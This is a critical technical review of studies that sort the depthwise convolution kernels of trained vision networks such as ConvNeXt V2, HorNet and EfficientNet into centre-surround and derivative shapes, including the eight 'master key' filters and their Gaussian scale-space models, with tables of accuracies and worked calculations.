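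White noise is a weak baseline, though. Trained kernels might simply be smooth, with similar neighbouring weights, for reasons unrelated to spots or edges, and smooth kernels vary in far fewer ways. For example, 7×7 pieces cut from white noise blurred with a Gaussian one pixel wide effectively vary along about ten independent directions instead of 48. Their cosines with a typical template have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the required 0.7 is only a little more than two standard deviations from zero. A match is likelier still because the templates are themselves smooth and each kernel is assigned the best of ten or so shapes. Finding how many smooth random kernels would pass requires a simulation, but it could easily be a sizeable fraction.

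Babaiee and colleagues report no control with random kernels, either white or smooth. Early training of a ConvMixer network is a partial substitute for the white-noise control, since its kernels are still close to their random starting values, and few of them pass. Many kernels from some fully trained networks also fail, so the threshold does reject real kernels. But we can't tell from either result how much of the 97% in the best-sorted networks is due to smoothness alone. Smoothness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random smooth kernels would not peak in the exact middle as consistently as the printed samples do, though this argument rests on looking at the samples rather than on the percentage.

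### Blurs in the on-centre class

The weakness that matters most for centre-surround kernels lies in the first step of the method, the subtraction of the mean. Take seven points in a row, a Gaussian with $\sigma=1$, and a DoG that consists of the same Gaussian minus one with $\sigma=2$. The Gaussian is a plain blur with no negative weight anywhere, while the outer four weights of the DoG are negative. As they stand, their cosine is 0.77. After centring and scaling they are:

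| Position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −0.37 | −0.24 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| DoG | −0.28 | −0.31 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |

Both now have negative flanks, and the cosine between them is 0.98. It is also 0.98 for the two-dimensional versions on a 7×7 grid. Their dissimilarity is therefore about 0.02, less than a tenth of what the threshold allows, so a blur and a real centre-surround kernel can receive the same label with equally good scores.

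First derivatives have a milder form of the same problem. The derivative of a Gaussian and the derivative of a DoG also have a cosine similarity of 0.98 on the 7×7 grid, though centring doesn't cause this, since the weights of both already sum to zero. The labels refer to derivatives of DoGs, but plain Gaussian derivatives would match the decoded kernels almost as well.

*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* reports, from visual inspection of MobileNets and EfficientNets, that many kernels in the middle layers have one large weight at the centre and almost nothing elsewhere. It calls these identity kernels because they pass their input on unchanged. Once centred, an identity kernel has a cosine of 0.80 with a narrow Gaussian ($\sigma=0.7$) on a 7×7 grid, so it could also be classed as on-centre. The on-centre label can therefore cover kernels that blur, kernels that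 leave their input unchanged and kernels that compare a point with its surroundings.

For each label in ConvNeXt V2, Babaiee and colleagues plotted the sums of the original weights, before centring. First derivatives have sums around zero, as they should. The sums of on-centre and off-centre kernels mirror each other, with the on-centre sums larger, and crosses have much higher sums. In the figure's caption, they describe most clusters as having zero mean, which can be true because most of the ten labels are derivatives or leftovers. But if the on-centre and off-centre distributions mirror each other around zero, the typical on-centre kernel has a positive sum, and its surround, if it has one, doesn't balance its centre.

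A positive sum doesn't prove that the surround is missing, however. On a 7×7 grid, the DoG with widths 1 and 2 has positive weights that sum to 0.48 and negative weights that sum to −0.33. Its total is positive because the grid cuts off the outer part of the surround. A more useful number is the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{total size of the weights whose sign is opposite to the centre's}}{\text{total size of the weights that share the centre's sign}}.$$

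The value of $\rho$ is 0 for a blur and for an identity kernel, 0.69 for this truncated DoG, and 1 when the surround fully balances the centre. Anyone could compute it for every kernel from the published weights. Neither *Neural Echos* nor *Unveiling the Unseen* reports it, so we don't know how many of the labelled kernels have a real opposing surround, even in ConvNeXt V2, the network the group examined most closely.

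Adding a constant $c$ to all 49 weights of a kernel adds $49c$ times the local average of the feature map to the output. A bias adds the same amount everywhere, so it can compensate for a change in the filter's base level only if the local average is constant, which it usually isn't. Lindeberg and colleagues, who include two members of the original group, nevertheless remark in a footnote that they don't regard the base level as essential, because bias terms later in the network can compensate for it.

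On a uniform area of brightness 10, the 3×3 blur $B$ from the beginning gives 10 and its centred version gives 0, so adding a bias of 10 would correct the centred version there. On a uniform area of brightness 20, the blur gives 20, but the corrected version still gives 10. The network could restore the blur, but it would need another channel that carries the local average, not just a bias.

The group's later paper, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025), allows the same freedom. It describes most trained kernels as linear shifts $ax+b$ of eight filters. Changing $b$ alone can turn a blur into a spot with a negative surround.

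### Clustered shares

With these reservations, the shares still show large differences between networks:

| Model | Kernel size | Clustered share |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny | 7×7 | 97.33% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 7×7 | 95.21% |
| HorNet tiny | 7×7 | 80.71% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 5×5 | 73.78% |
| ConvMixer (768 channels, 32 layers) | 7×7 | 56.65% |
| MogaNet xlarge | 7×7 | 55.30% |

The abstract of *Unveiling the Unseen* gives figures of over 95% for ConvNeXt V2 and over 90% for ConvNeXt, but not all of the models reach them. In the full list, 13 of the 18 versions of ConvNeXt V2 exceed 95%, and 12 of the 22 versions of ConvNeXt exceed 90%.

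EfficientNet-B4's share isn't directly comparable with the others, because 5×5 kernels have a different autoencoder and a stricter threshold. The share also depends on how the network was trained. Three other listed versions of the same architecture have shares of 67.03%, 69.67% and 75.34%. The highest of the three was trained with Noisy Student, which adds many unlabelled photographs to the training set. For MobileNetV3 large, the published versions range from 78.03% to 87.09%. A difference of five or eight points between two architectures could therefore come from the training recipe.

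ConvMixer's low share is probably due to noise. Its kernels look noisy, and Babaiee and colleagues think many of them have the usual shapes underneath. Independent noise that makes up a fraction $f$ of a kernel's variance lowers its cosine with the clean shape to $\sqrt{1-f}$, so even a kernel with a perfect underlying shape fails once noise exceeds 51% of the variance. When the group started the same network from DoG-like kernels, 96% of them passed after training. This fits the idea that the noise is left over from the random starting values, but it also fits the simpler idea that kernels that start as DoGs tend to stay that way.

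### Do better networks have more clustered kernels?

Babaiee and colleagues write that models with higher accuracy generally had more clusterable filters, and they suggest a link between the patterns and a network's ability to generalise. Across the ten models for which their summary table gives both accuracy and the share of filters clustered, the rank correlation between the two is 0.32, which is weak and well within the range of chance for so small a sample. Much of the correlation comes from ConvMixer, which ranks last on both measures.

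Within families of networks the relationship runs the other way. These are the shares, in per cent, for models trained on the standard ImageNet set of 1,000 classes:

| Family | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 97.33 | – | 93.38 | 90.82 | 82.08 (huge) |
| ConvNeXt | 95.21 | 94.68 | 93.57 | 91.26 | – |
| HorNet | 80.71 | 79.09 | 72.86 | 68.58 | – |
| MogaNet | 80.82 | 78.87 | 70.22 | 58.49 | 55.30 (xlarge) |

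Every row falls from left to right. Larger members of a family are normally more accurate, and for ConvNeXt V2 the figures are available: 83.0% for tiny, 84.9% for base, 85.8% for large and 86.3% for huge. The most accurate of the four has the lowest share by a wide margin. (For the large version, *Unveiling the Unseen* gives an accuracy of 84.3%, and Babaiee and colleagues give 85.8% in *Neural Echos*, where 84.3% is the figure for the original ConvNeXt large. The later table probably repeats the wrong number. With 84.3%, the large version would rank below base in accuracy and the share would no longer fall at every step, but huge would still have the highest accuracy and the lowest share.)

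The effect of more training data is also mixed. Networks trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes, usually perform better. In ConvNeXt V2, they also have a higher share at every size that can be compared. The gain ranges from less than one point in the tiny version to more than ten points in the huge one, which rises from 82.08% to 92.41%. In the original ConvNeXt, the share drops from 95.21% to about 88% in the tiny version and by two points in the large version, and it hardly changes in the small and base versions.

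*CNN Filter DB* (2022) offers a possible reason for the decline with size. In this survey, Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks with more parameters than they need develop sparse or repetitive filters. This degeneration accounted for most of the differences between groups of networks, and real differences in structure for only a small part. A huge network trained on 1.2 million photographs may have many kernels that training barely shaped, which would be classed as "others". The ten-point rise in ConvNeXt V2 huge with more data fits this explanation, but the drop in ConvNeXt tiny doesn't. Neither team tested the connection.

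*Neural Echos* reports that the leftover group is considerably smaller in ConvNeXt V2 than in ConvNeXt, while accuracy is higher. Babaiee and colleagues read this as a sign that centre-surround kernels have a pivotal role in performance. But V2 introduced both global response normalisation and a new form of self-supervised pre-training, and either could have raised accuracy and cleaned up the kernels without one effect causing the other. Within V2, as the table shows, cleaner kernels and higher accuracy don't go together.

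The mixture of labels is mostly consistent within each architecture. Large and small versions of ConvNeXt have much the same proportions of on-centre, off-centre and first-derivative kernels, and the same is true of HorNet. MogaNet and ConvNeXt V2 are exceptions. The proportion of first derivatives varies among MogaNet models, and the ConvNeXt V2 models split into a group of eleven and a group of seven with different mixtures. Merging the cross labels with the corresponding spot labels removes the difference between these two groups, which suggests that they differ only in how they divide their kernels between spots and crosses.

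After merging, the on and off versions were about equally common in all ConvNeXt V2 models. An even split is expected if a kernel's sign is arbitrary, as in a plain depthwise-separable convolution, because training then would not favour light spots over dark ones. It needs no biological explanation, although the retina also has on-centre and off-centre cells.

### From spots to crosses

Babaiee and colleagues counted the labels in each of the 18 depthwise layers of ConvNeXt V2 tiny. Spots dominate the early layers. In later layers, the proportions of spots and first derivatives fall and the proportion of crosses rises, and nearly all the common kernels in the last layer are crosses. Second derivatives are the rarest labelled shape.

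In EfficientNet-B4's 5×5 kernels, spots are also the most common shape, followed by first derivatives, but crosses are far rarer. Unusually, most kernels in the first 5×5 layer match nothing on the strip. The clustered shares for the whole network hide such differences between layers, because wide late layers contain many more kernels than narrow early ones. In ConvNeXt tiny, the last three of the 18 layers hold 2,304 of the 6,624 kernels, or 35%, so the shapes in the last stage strongly affect any total.

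Nobody has a settled formula for the crosses. The authors tried the sum of two Gaussians, one for the row and one for the column:

$$C(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma$ between 0.4 and 0.8, $C$ looks much like the real crosses, except that those have a stronger centre. $C$ is positive everywhere, so if the formula is roughly right, an on-centre cross has no opposing surround and computes a weighted average along its row and column. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but the high sums it reports for crosses also suggest this. The last layer of ConvNeXt V2 tiny would then contain hardly any kernels that compare a centre with its surroundings, although all its crosses have "on-centre" or "off-centre" in their labels.

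The boundary between spots and crosses is also not sharp. On a 7×7 grid, this formula with $\sigma=0.6$ has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a plain Gaussian of width 1, once both are centred. An ideal cross would therefore pass the threshold as a spot if the strip contained no crosses. This makes it less surprising that one label could replace the other between two groups of ConvNeXt V2 models while everything else stayed the same.

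Babaiee and colleagues do not identify what causes the crosses, but where the crosses appear may be a clue. In the last stage, the feature map of a 224-pixel image is only 7 positions wide, the same as the kernel. A kernel centred on the map covers all of it, but at a corner only 16 of its 49 weights lie on the map, and the other 33 lie on padding, a border of zeros around the map. These kernels therefore learn under quite different conditions from those in the first stage, where the map is 56 positions wide.

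*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* reported a similar trend earlier in other networks. Many depthwise kernels resemble the standard Sobel and Laplacian edge detectors, and the proportion of these kernels decreases in later layers while the proportion of blur-like kernels increases. Blurs are common again in the last depthwise layer, as they are in layers that reduce the resolution. The team judged this by eye and gives no counts, but they looked at the kernels without subtracting the mean and called a spot without a surround a blur. The two studies' results match well on the decline of edge-like kernels with depth, but they match on what replaces those kernels only if many of the late spots and crosses are taken to be averaging kernels.

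### Squares, a blank layer and very large kernels

The square kernels appear in almost all the models with 5×5 kernels, but only in one or two layers of each. Each has a solid block, larger than the usual spots, in the upper left or lower right corner. Within a model, the block is always in the same corner, whether it is light or dark.

In EfficientNet-B4, the squares occur in the layer with index 22. To check whether this was an accident of one training run, Babaiee and colleagues trained the network twice more from different random starting values, for 50 epochs each. Both runs gave a similar distribution of shapes over the layers, so the squares must come from the architecture, the data or the training procedure rather than the starting values.

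The authors guess that a larger block doesn't fit in the middle of a 5×5 kernel. This explanation is incomplete, because a 3×3 block would fit. It becomes more plausible given that the layer with index 22 halves the resolution in EfficientNet-B4's published layout. Such a layer has to summarise pairs of neighbouring positions, say 0 and 1, whose midpoint, 0.5, lies between two grid points. A 5×5 kernel can centre an average on such a point only if it leaves out one row and one column, which leaves a 4×4 block in a corner. The choice of corner would depend on which side of the feature map gets more padding, and this is fixed for the whole model, as the observed corners are.

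*Mind the Pad* (2020) provides some evidence for the role of padding in other networks. It examines ResNet and MobileNet models whose downsampling layers effectively pad only the left and top sides. A few of the average filters near those layers are starkly asymmetric, and the asymmetry shrinks when the padding uses values copied from the feature map instead of zeros. Padding could also explain the squares, but nobody seems to have retrained an EfficientNet with different padding to see whether they move to the other corner. One layer doesn't fit this explanation. The layer with index 6 in EfficientNet-B4, which contains all the unrecognised kernels, also has 5×5 kernels and halves the resolution, but it has no squares.

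One of HorNet Tiny's 25 depthwise layers, the one with index 14, has almost no clustered kernels, and kernels sampled from it at random look unlike any in layers 13 and 15. The small, base and large versions of HorNet have no such layer. Babaiee and colleagues investigated this and found no cause. They don't report retraining HorNet Tiny, so the anomaly could be systematic or a fault in one training run.

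Finally, the group looked at RepLKNet-XL, whose 27×27 depthwise kernels could each hold a very wide spot or a whole arrangement of stripes. In the printed examples, the familiar shapes occupy a small area in the middle of the kernel, and such examples are most common in the early layers. The group selected these examples and gives no counts for this network, but the examples suggest that the shapes have a characteristic size in pixels and don't grow to fill the kernel. That would agree with ConvNeXt's design tests, in which accuracy stopped improving beyond a kernel width of seven.

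### Other groups

Since the weights are public, other researchers could repeat the sorting without training any networks. As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have done so. The 2025 papers on master key filters come from the same team, and so do Lindeberg's two co-authors.

Two earlier studies that used other methods come closest to independent evidence for the clustering. The 2022 visual inspection of MobileNets and EfficientNets supports the existence of spots, blurs and edge-like kernels in depthwise layers, though these names imply less than the clustering's. Gavrikov and Keuper's much larger survey from the same year, *CNN Filter DB*, describes the kernels of hundreds of networks as fairly similar across most groupings and finds the most specialised ones in the last layers. This agrees with the steady mixture of shapes within an architecture and with the change towards the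 end of ConvNeXt V2. But the survey compared distributions of weights without naming shapes, so its figures can't be used to check a count of on-centre kernels.

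## Reducing the kernels to eight and fitting Gaussian models

The clustered shares measure how close a network's kernels are to a strip of standard shapes, but not whether the remaining differences affect its performance. Babaiee's group tested this by replacing the kernels of trained networks with copies of a few shapes and measuring how much accuracy remained. *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) reported that ConvNeXt V2 lost very little accuracy on ImageNet with only eight different frozen filters. The full study, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), lists the numerical values of all eight filters in its appendix, so anyone can check what they do.

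### Overwriting a kernel with its nearest match

The candidate shapes come from a one-number autoencoder like the one the group had used for sorting. Take a trained kernel $f$ and a candidate $f'$, both written as lists of 49 weights. The method looks for the two numbers $a$ and $b$ that bring $af'+b$ as close as possible to $f$, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences. This is ordinary linear regression. If $f'$ has zero mean and unit length, the answer is

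$$a=f\cdot f',\qquad b=\bar f,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average weight of $f$. The squared error that remains is $\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2(1-\cos^2\theta)$, where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine between the mean-centred kernel and the candidate. The best candidate is therefore the one with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign.

Because the sign is ignored, one candidate covers both an on-centre kernel and its off-centre negative, for which $a$ is negative. Each overwritten kernel keeps exactly the sum of weights it had before, because $b$ equals its original average. Since $a$ and $b$ vary between kernels, the eight filters can produce many more than eight different kernels. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise kernels with 324,576 weights. After the replacement, each kernel still has its own $a$ and $b$, 13,248 numbers in all, besides the choice among eight shapes.

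Babaiee and colleagues overwrote every depthwise kernel in seven networks this way and measured accuracy on ImageNet without any retraining. In per cent:

| Network | Original kernels | 50 evenly spaced candidates | 25 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | 8 from the greedy search | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 80.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 23.4 | 73.1 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 0.10 |
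| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.9 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 1.4 | 79.3 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 85.8 | 83.2 | 79.6 | 3.0 | 81.2 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 0.09 |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 0.96 |
| HorNet Small | 83.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 1.0 |

Eight random filters reduce ConvNeXt V2 to chance accuracy, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. This is a weak control, since a random pattern of 49 weights resembles no smooth kernel. The ten evenly spaced candidates are a better control because they come from the same strip as the successful eight, and they still leave four of the five ConvNeXt V2 models at 3% or less. The choice of shapes evidently matters much more than the number of them.

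### The greedy search

To find a better list, the group started from the 50 evenly spaced candidates and worked on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny alone. They removed one candidate, overwrote the kernels using the other 49, measured the accuracy and put the candidate back. After doing this for all 50, they permanently dropped the one whose removal lowered accuracy the least. They repeated the procedure with 49 candidates, then 48, and so on. A full search takes 1,274 accuracy measurements.

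Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates remained, and the curve bent sharply at around eight. The group then took the ten best, added four close neighbours of each from the strip, and ran the search again on these 50, stopping at eight, just past the bend. A search on the smaller Pico model produced a similar set.

A greedy search never restores a candidate after dropping it, so a better set of eight may exist. The choice of eight also depends on where one places the bend in the curve. Still, the result transfers to HorNet, which has a different design and was not used in the search. HorNet keeps 76.0% with the same eight filters.

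Overwriting the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny raises its error rate from 17.0% to 23.3%. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that the networks' kernels are "predominantly" linear shifts of the eight. The accuracies support a weaker claim, that the eight preserve most of the information the later layers use. They don't measure how closely each kernel fits its match, and the group doesn't report the fitting errors.

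The Huge model had the lowest clustered share of the ConvNeXt V2 models trained on the standard ImageNet set, about 82%, yet it lost the least accuracy from the overwriting, 3.5 points. Many of its kernels that resembled nothing on the strip must have contributed little to its accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that oversized networks develop degenerate filters would explain this well.

### Discrete Gaussians and differences

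Babaiee and colleagues compared four of the eight filters with textbook formulas by eye. Two of the researchers then worked with Tony Lindeberg, a specialist in scale-space theory, which derives Gaussian blurs and Gaussian derivatives from symmetry requirements on a vision system. They fitted explicit models to all eight filters. Each model combines a blur with a small difference operator.

The obvious way to put a Gaussian blur on a pixel grid is to read off the bell curve at whole-number positions. This works badly for narrow curves. With $\sigma=0.4$ the weights are 0.044, 0.997 and 0.044, which sum to 1.085 instead of 1 and have a variance of 0.08 instead of 0.16. Lindeberg and colleagues used the discrete analogue of the Gaussian instead:

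$$T(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2}I_n(\sigma^2).$$

The $I_n$ are modified Bessel functions, which standard software can compute. One can think of $T$ as the result of very many tiny three-pixel blurs applied one after another. Its weights sum to exactly 1, its variance is exactly $\sigma^2$, and blurring twice adds the variances, as for the continuous curve. In two dimensions, the model multiplies a horizontal $T$ by a vertical one, each with its own $\sigma$.

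The differences come in three forms, here written for the horizontal direction:

$$\begin{aligned}(\delta_{x+}h)(m,n)&=h(m+1,n)-h(m,n),\\(\delta_{x-}h)(m,n)&=h(m,n)-h(m-1,n),\\(\delta_xh)(m,n)&=\tfrac12\bigl[h(m+1,n)-h(m-1,n)\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

The operators $\delta_{x+}$ and $\delta_{x-}$ compare a pixel with its neighbour on one side, so the comparison is centred half a pixel away from the kernel's middle. The operator $\delta_x$ compares the two neighbours with each other and is centred on the middle. Applying them to $T$ gives blurred versions of the same comparisons. These are the learned filters and their models, up to sign:

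| Filter | Main weights as learned | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 below the centre, −0.23 at the centre | $\delta_{y+}T$ |
| 2 | 0.85 to the right of the centre, −0.46 at the centre | $\delta_{x-}T$ |
| 3 | 0.88 above the centre, −0.36 at the centre | $\delta_{y-}T$ |
| 4 | 0.87 to the left of the centre, −0.35 at the centre, −0.30 to the right | $\delta_{x+}T$ |
| 5 | 0.54 to the left, −0.53 to the right | $\delta_xT$ |
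| 6 | −0.47 above, 0.68 below | $\delta_yT$ |
| 7 | 0.98 at the centre, −0.07 to 0 elsewhere | identity $-\,\gamma\nabla^2T$ |
| 8 | 0.92 at the centre, 0.15 or 0.16 at its four neighbours, about −0.04 almost everywhere else | $T$ |

In the model of Filter 7, $\nabla^2$ is the five-point Laplacian, which adds a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. The model is therefore an identity kernel minus a multiple of a Laplacian of Gaussian (LoG). A LoG is the sum of a Gaussian's second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. It has a negative centre and a positive surround, much like a DoG with its sign reversed, so subtracting it strengthens the centre against its surroundings. Photographers call this operation sharpening. With the fitted values $\gamma\approx0.52$ and $\sigma\approx0.65$, the centre weight is 1.77, each of its four neighbours is −0.07,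 each diagonal neighbour is −0.06, and the whole kernel sums to 1.

### Measured offsets and alignment

To compare learned filters with models, Lindeberg and colleagues treated the absolute weights of a filter as a distribution of mass over the grid and computed its mean position and its variance:

$$M=\frac{\sum_p p\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p|h(p)|},\qquad V=\frac{\sum_p pp^{T}|h(p)|}{\sum_p|h(p)|}-MM^{T}.$$

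For a pure difference between neighbouring pixels, the mean lies half a pixel off centre. Filters 1 to 4 are off centre by 0.60, 0.56, 0.69 and 0.58 pixels along one axis, and by less than 0.1 along the other. Filters 5 to 8 are within 0.1 pixels of the centre in both directions. In *Quest*, Babaiee and colleagues had likened Filters 1 to 4 to central difference operators, but the measured offsets show that they are closer to differences between neighbouring pixels.

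The printed weights show why the offsets all exceed one half. In a pure difference the two weights are equal and opposite, but in Filter 1 the positive weight is four times as large as the negative one. After mean-centring, Filter 1 has a cosine of 0.95 with a kernel that has a single weight just below the centre, but only about 0.84 with its fitted model. Such a single-weight kernel shifts the feature map by one pixel rather than detecting edges. Filter 2 resembles a difference more than a displacement, and Filters 3 and 4 are about equally close to both. The name "first derivative" therefore fits some of these four filters only loosely.

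The variance matrix also shows how well a filter lines up with the pixel grid. A Gaussian derivative at 45 degrees would give a correlation of 1/3 between the horizontal and vertical positions. In the eight learned filters, the correlation is at most 0.04 in absolute value. For Filters 5 and 6, the variance along the derivative's direction is 2.1 times the variance across it, close to the factor of 2 for a Gaussian derivative.

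However, this measurement covers only eight selected shapes, not the 6,624 kernels, so it can't establish that diagonal kernels are rare in the network.

### One scale estimate, step by step

Filter 8 is the simplest to fit because the only adjustable parameter in its model is the width of the blur. As printed, its horizontal variance is 2.38, which would imply $\sigma=\sqrt{2.38}=1.54$. That is too wide for a filter whose weights have almost vanished two pixels from the centre. The background of −0.04 inflates the variance because each absolute weight is multiplied by its squared distance from the centre. A weight of 0.04 three pixels away counts as much as a weight of 0.36 next to the centre, and there are dozens of background weights.

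To correct for this, Lindeberg and colleagues first subtracted a constant from all 49 weights, chosen to minimise the spread. For Filter 8, the constant is −0.0386 and the variance drops to 0.70, which would give $\sigma=0.83$. They then multiplied the absolute weights by a discrete Gaussian with $\sigma=1$ before computing the variance, so that distant weights count for less. This reduces the variance to 0.152.

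This last number is no longer the filter's own variance, so its square root isn't the answer either. One has to find the $\sigma$ for which the model $T$, after the same multiplication, also gives 0.152. Trying $\sigma=0.609$:

| Distance from centre | $T(n;0.609)$ | $T(n;1)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.466 | 0.3326 |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.208 | 0.0271 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.0006 |

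The variance of the products, counting both sides, is

$$\frac{2\,(1\times0.0271+4\times0.0006)}{0.3326+2\,(0.0271+0.0006)}\approx0.152,$$

so the horizontal scale is 0.609. The vertical one comes out at 0.601. At this scale the blur is very light. The centre pixel holds about half of the total weight and its four direct neighbours hold most of the rest.

### Why the fitting methods disagree

This calculation, which matches the spread of discrete models, is one of six ways Lindeberg and colleagues chose the scales. Another uses the same measured spreads with formulas for continuous Gaussians. The other four minimise the sum of either absolute or squared errors between the filter and its model, with either one scale for both directions or a separate scale for each.

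For Filter 8, five of the six methods give values between 0.59 and 0.64. The continuous formula gives 0.55, but it assumes that the weighting Gaussian is as wide as the filter, whereas that Gaussian had a width of 1. With the widths used, the formula would give 0.42. Grid effects are large when the blur is narrower than a pixel.

For Filter 4, the estimates of the vertical scale range from 0.46 down to exactly 0, which means no vertical blur. They differ because the model doesn't have the right shape at any scale. Blurring a difference between two neighbouring pixels always leaves the two main weights equal in size, but the learned weights are 0.87 and −0.35. Each method weighs this mismatch differently. Squared error penalises the mismatch at the largest weights most, while absolute error gives more influence to the many small deviations in the background. The spread measure compares only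 how far the weights lie from the centre, not their heights. When a model fits well, as it does for Filter 8, the methods give similar estimates.

Lindeberg and colleagues settled the matter by experiment. They overwrote every kernel of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with $af'+b$, taking $f'$ from the idealised filters, and again didn't retrain:

| How the scales were chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Spread, matched to discrete models | 65.70 |
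| Spread, continuous formula | 63.96 |
| Squared error, one scale per filter | 63.80 |
| Absolute error, two scales per filter | 62.70 |
| Squared error, two scales per filter | 62.33 |
| Absolute error, one scale per filter | 60.97 |

A closer fit to the eight filters doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Allowing two scales can only reduce the squared error, but it lowers accuracy from 63.80% to 62.33%. The best result, 65.70%, is 11 points below the learned eight in the same test (76.7%) and 17 points below the untouched network. Lindeberg and colleagues' claim that scale-space filters approximate the learned ones very well is true of Filters 7 and 8, which each have a cosine of about 0.99 with the model. The loss of accuracy more likely comes from the unbalanced Filters 1 to 4, but nobody has tested this by idealising some of the eight and leaving the others as learned.

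### Training with frozen filters

Overwriting is a harsh test because the rest of the network has adapted to the original kernels. Both teams therefore also trained networks whose depthwise kernels were fixed copies of the eight. Lindeberg and colleagues ran each version of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny three times:

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy (%), mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| All 6,624 trainable | 82.79 ± 0.09 |
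| Eight learned filters, frozen | 82.70 ± 0.02 |
| Eight idealised filters, frozen | 82.55 ± 0.03 |
| Eight idealised filters, trainable scales | 82.61 ± 0.06 |

The 17-point gap has shrunk to a quarter of a point, or about 125 of the 50,000 test images. The remaining difference is probably real, since it is large compared with the variation between runs. The gap of 0.10 between the eight learned filters and the full model is about as large as the full model's variation. It is unclear from three runs whether trainable scales help at all.

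Lindeberg and colleagues describe this as training from scratch, but the network relied on earlier training in two ways. All the other weights started from published values pre-trained with FCMAE, a procedure in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of images before it sees any labels. And to decide which of the eight filters each channel should get, the team found the closest match for each kernel in a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. The experiment therefore shows that a network can work with standardised versions of the kernels it would have learned, in the channels where it would have learned them. It doesn't show that training would succeed with the eight filters assigned to channels at random, and neither paper describes such a run.

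The same doubt affects the earlier results. In *Quest*, Babaiee and colleagues also write of training from scratch, for 300 epochs, and their accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Training | V2 Pico | V2 Tiny | V2 Base | V2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no pre-training | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, with FCMAE pre-training | 80.3 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Eight frozen filters | 80.2 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

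At every size, the frozen networks' accuracy falls between that of the two ordinary networks. Fixing the kernels raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points over ordinary training if the frozen networks started from random values, but lowered it by 0.1 to 0.4 points if they started from FCMAE weights. The FCMAE comparison is probably the right one. *Quest* doesn't mention pre-trained values for the frozen networks, but Lindeberg and colleagues do, and their figure for the eight learned filters rounds to the same 82.7%. For HorNet Tiny, freezing the eight filters lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 81.8%.

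In the version with trainable scales, the learned scales for the plain Gaussian average about 0.8 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so some channels blur much more than others. Lindeberg and colleagues contrast this with "relatively low" variation for the other seven filters. That description fits the two centred derivatives, but for some of the shifted differences the standard deviation is more than half the mean, proportionally nearly as much as for the plain Gaussian.

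### The missing second derivatives

None of the eight filters is a second derivative, the shape that responds to thin lines. One reason is that second derivatives were the rarest labelled shape in the clustering, so the search could drop them cheaply. Lindeberg and colleagues give another. Subtracting one shifted difference from the other produces a second difference:

$$\delta_{x+}-\delta_{x-}=(0,-1,1)-(-1,1,0)=(1,-2,1)=\delta_{xx}.$$

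A network with both shifted differences could therefore combine them into a line detector in the pointwise step. This would also explain why the search kept separate differences on either side of the centre, even though a single centred difference would be enough to find edges.

But each depthwise kernel acts on its own channel, and the subtraction only works if both kernels receive the same feature map. Suppose $\delta_{x+}$ acts on channel $X_1$ and $\delta_{x-}$ on channel $X_2$. A pointwise step that subtracts the results gives

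$$\delta_{x+}X_1-\delta_{x-}X_2=\delta_{xx}X_2+\delta_{x+}(X_1-X_2).$$

The first term is the desired second derivative. The second is an edge response to the difference between the two channels, and it vanishes only if their maps are identical or differ by a constant. In ConvNeXt, the normalisation between the two steps disturbs the sum further. The argument therefore applies to the population of channels, as Lindeberg and colleagues point out. With hundreds of channels, many of them probably related, approximate second derivatives are available somewhere in the layer, but we can't claim that two particular kernels form one.

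Even with identical channels, Filters 1 to 4 give second derivatives only along the rows and columns. For lines at other angles, the network would also need the mixed derivative $\delta_{xy}$, which compares the two diagonals of a 3×3 square. Lindeberg and colleagues suggest adding it as a ninth filter but haven't tried it. Two successive layers could supply it without a new filter by taking a vertical derivative and then a horizontal one, though the nonlinear step between them could change the result.

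### How many of the kernels are centre-surround

Lindeberg and colleagues matched the 6,624 trained kernels of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to the idealised filters. Of these, 4,176 (63%) matched the plain Gaussian, 915 (14%) the sharpening filter and 1,533 (23%) the six first derivatives. The centred vertical derivative was by far the most common of the six, with 705 kernels, compared with 154 for its horizontal counterpart. Neither team comments on this imbalance.

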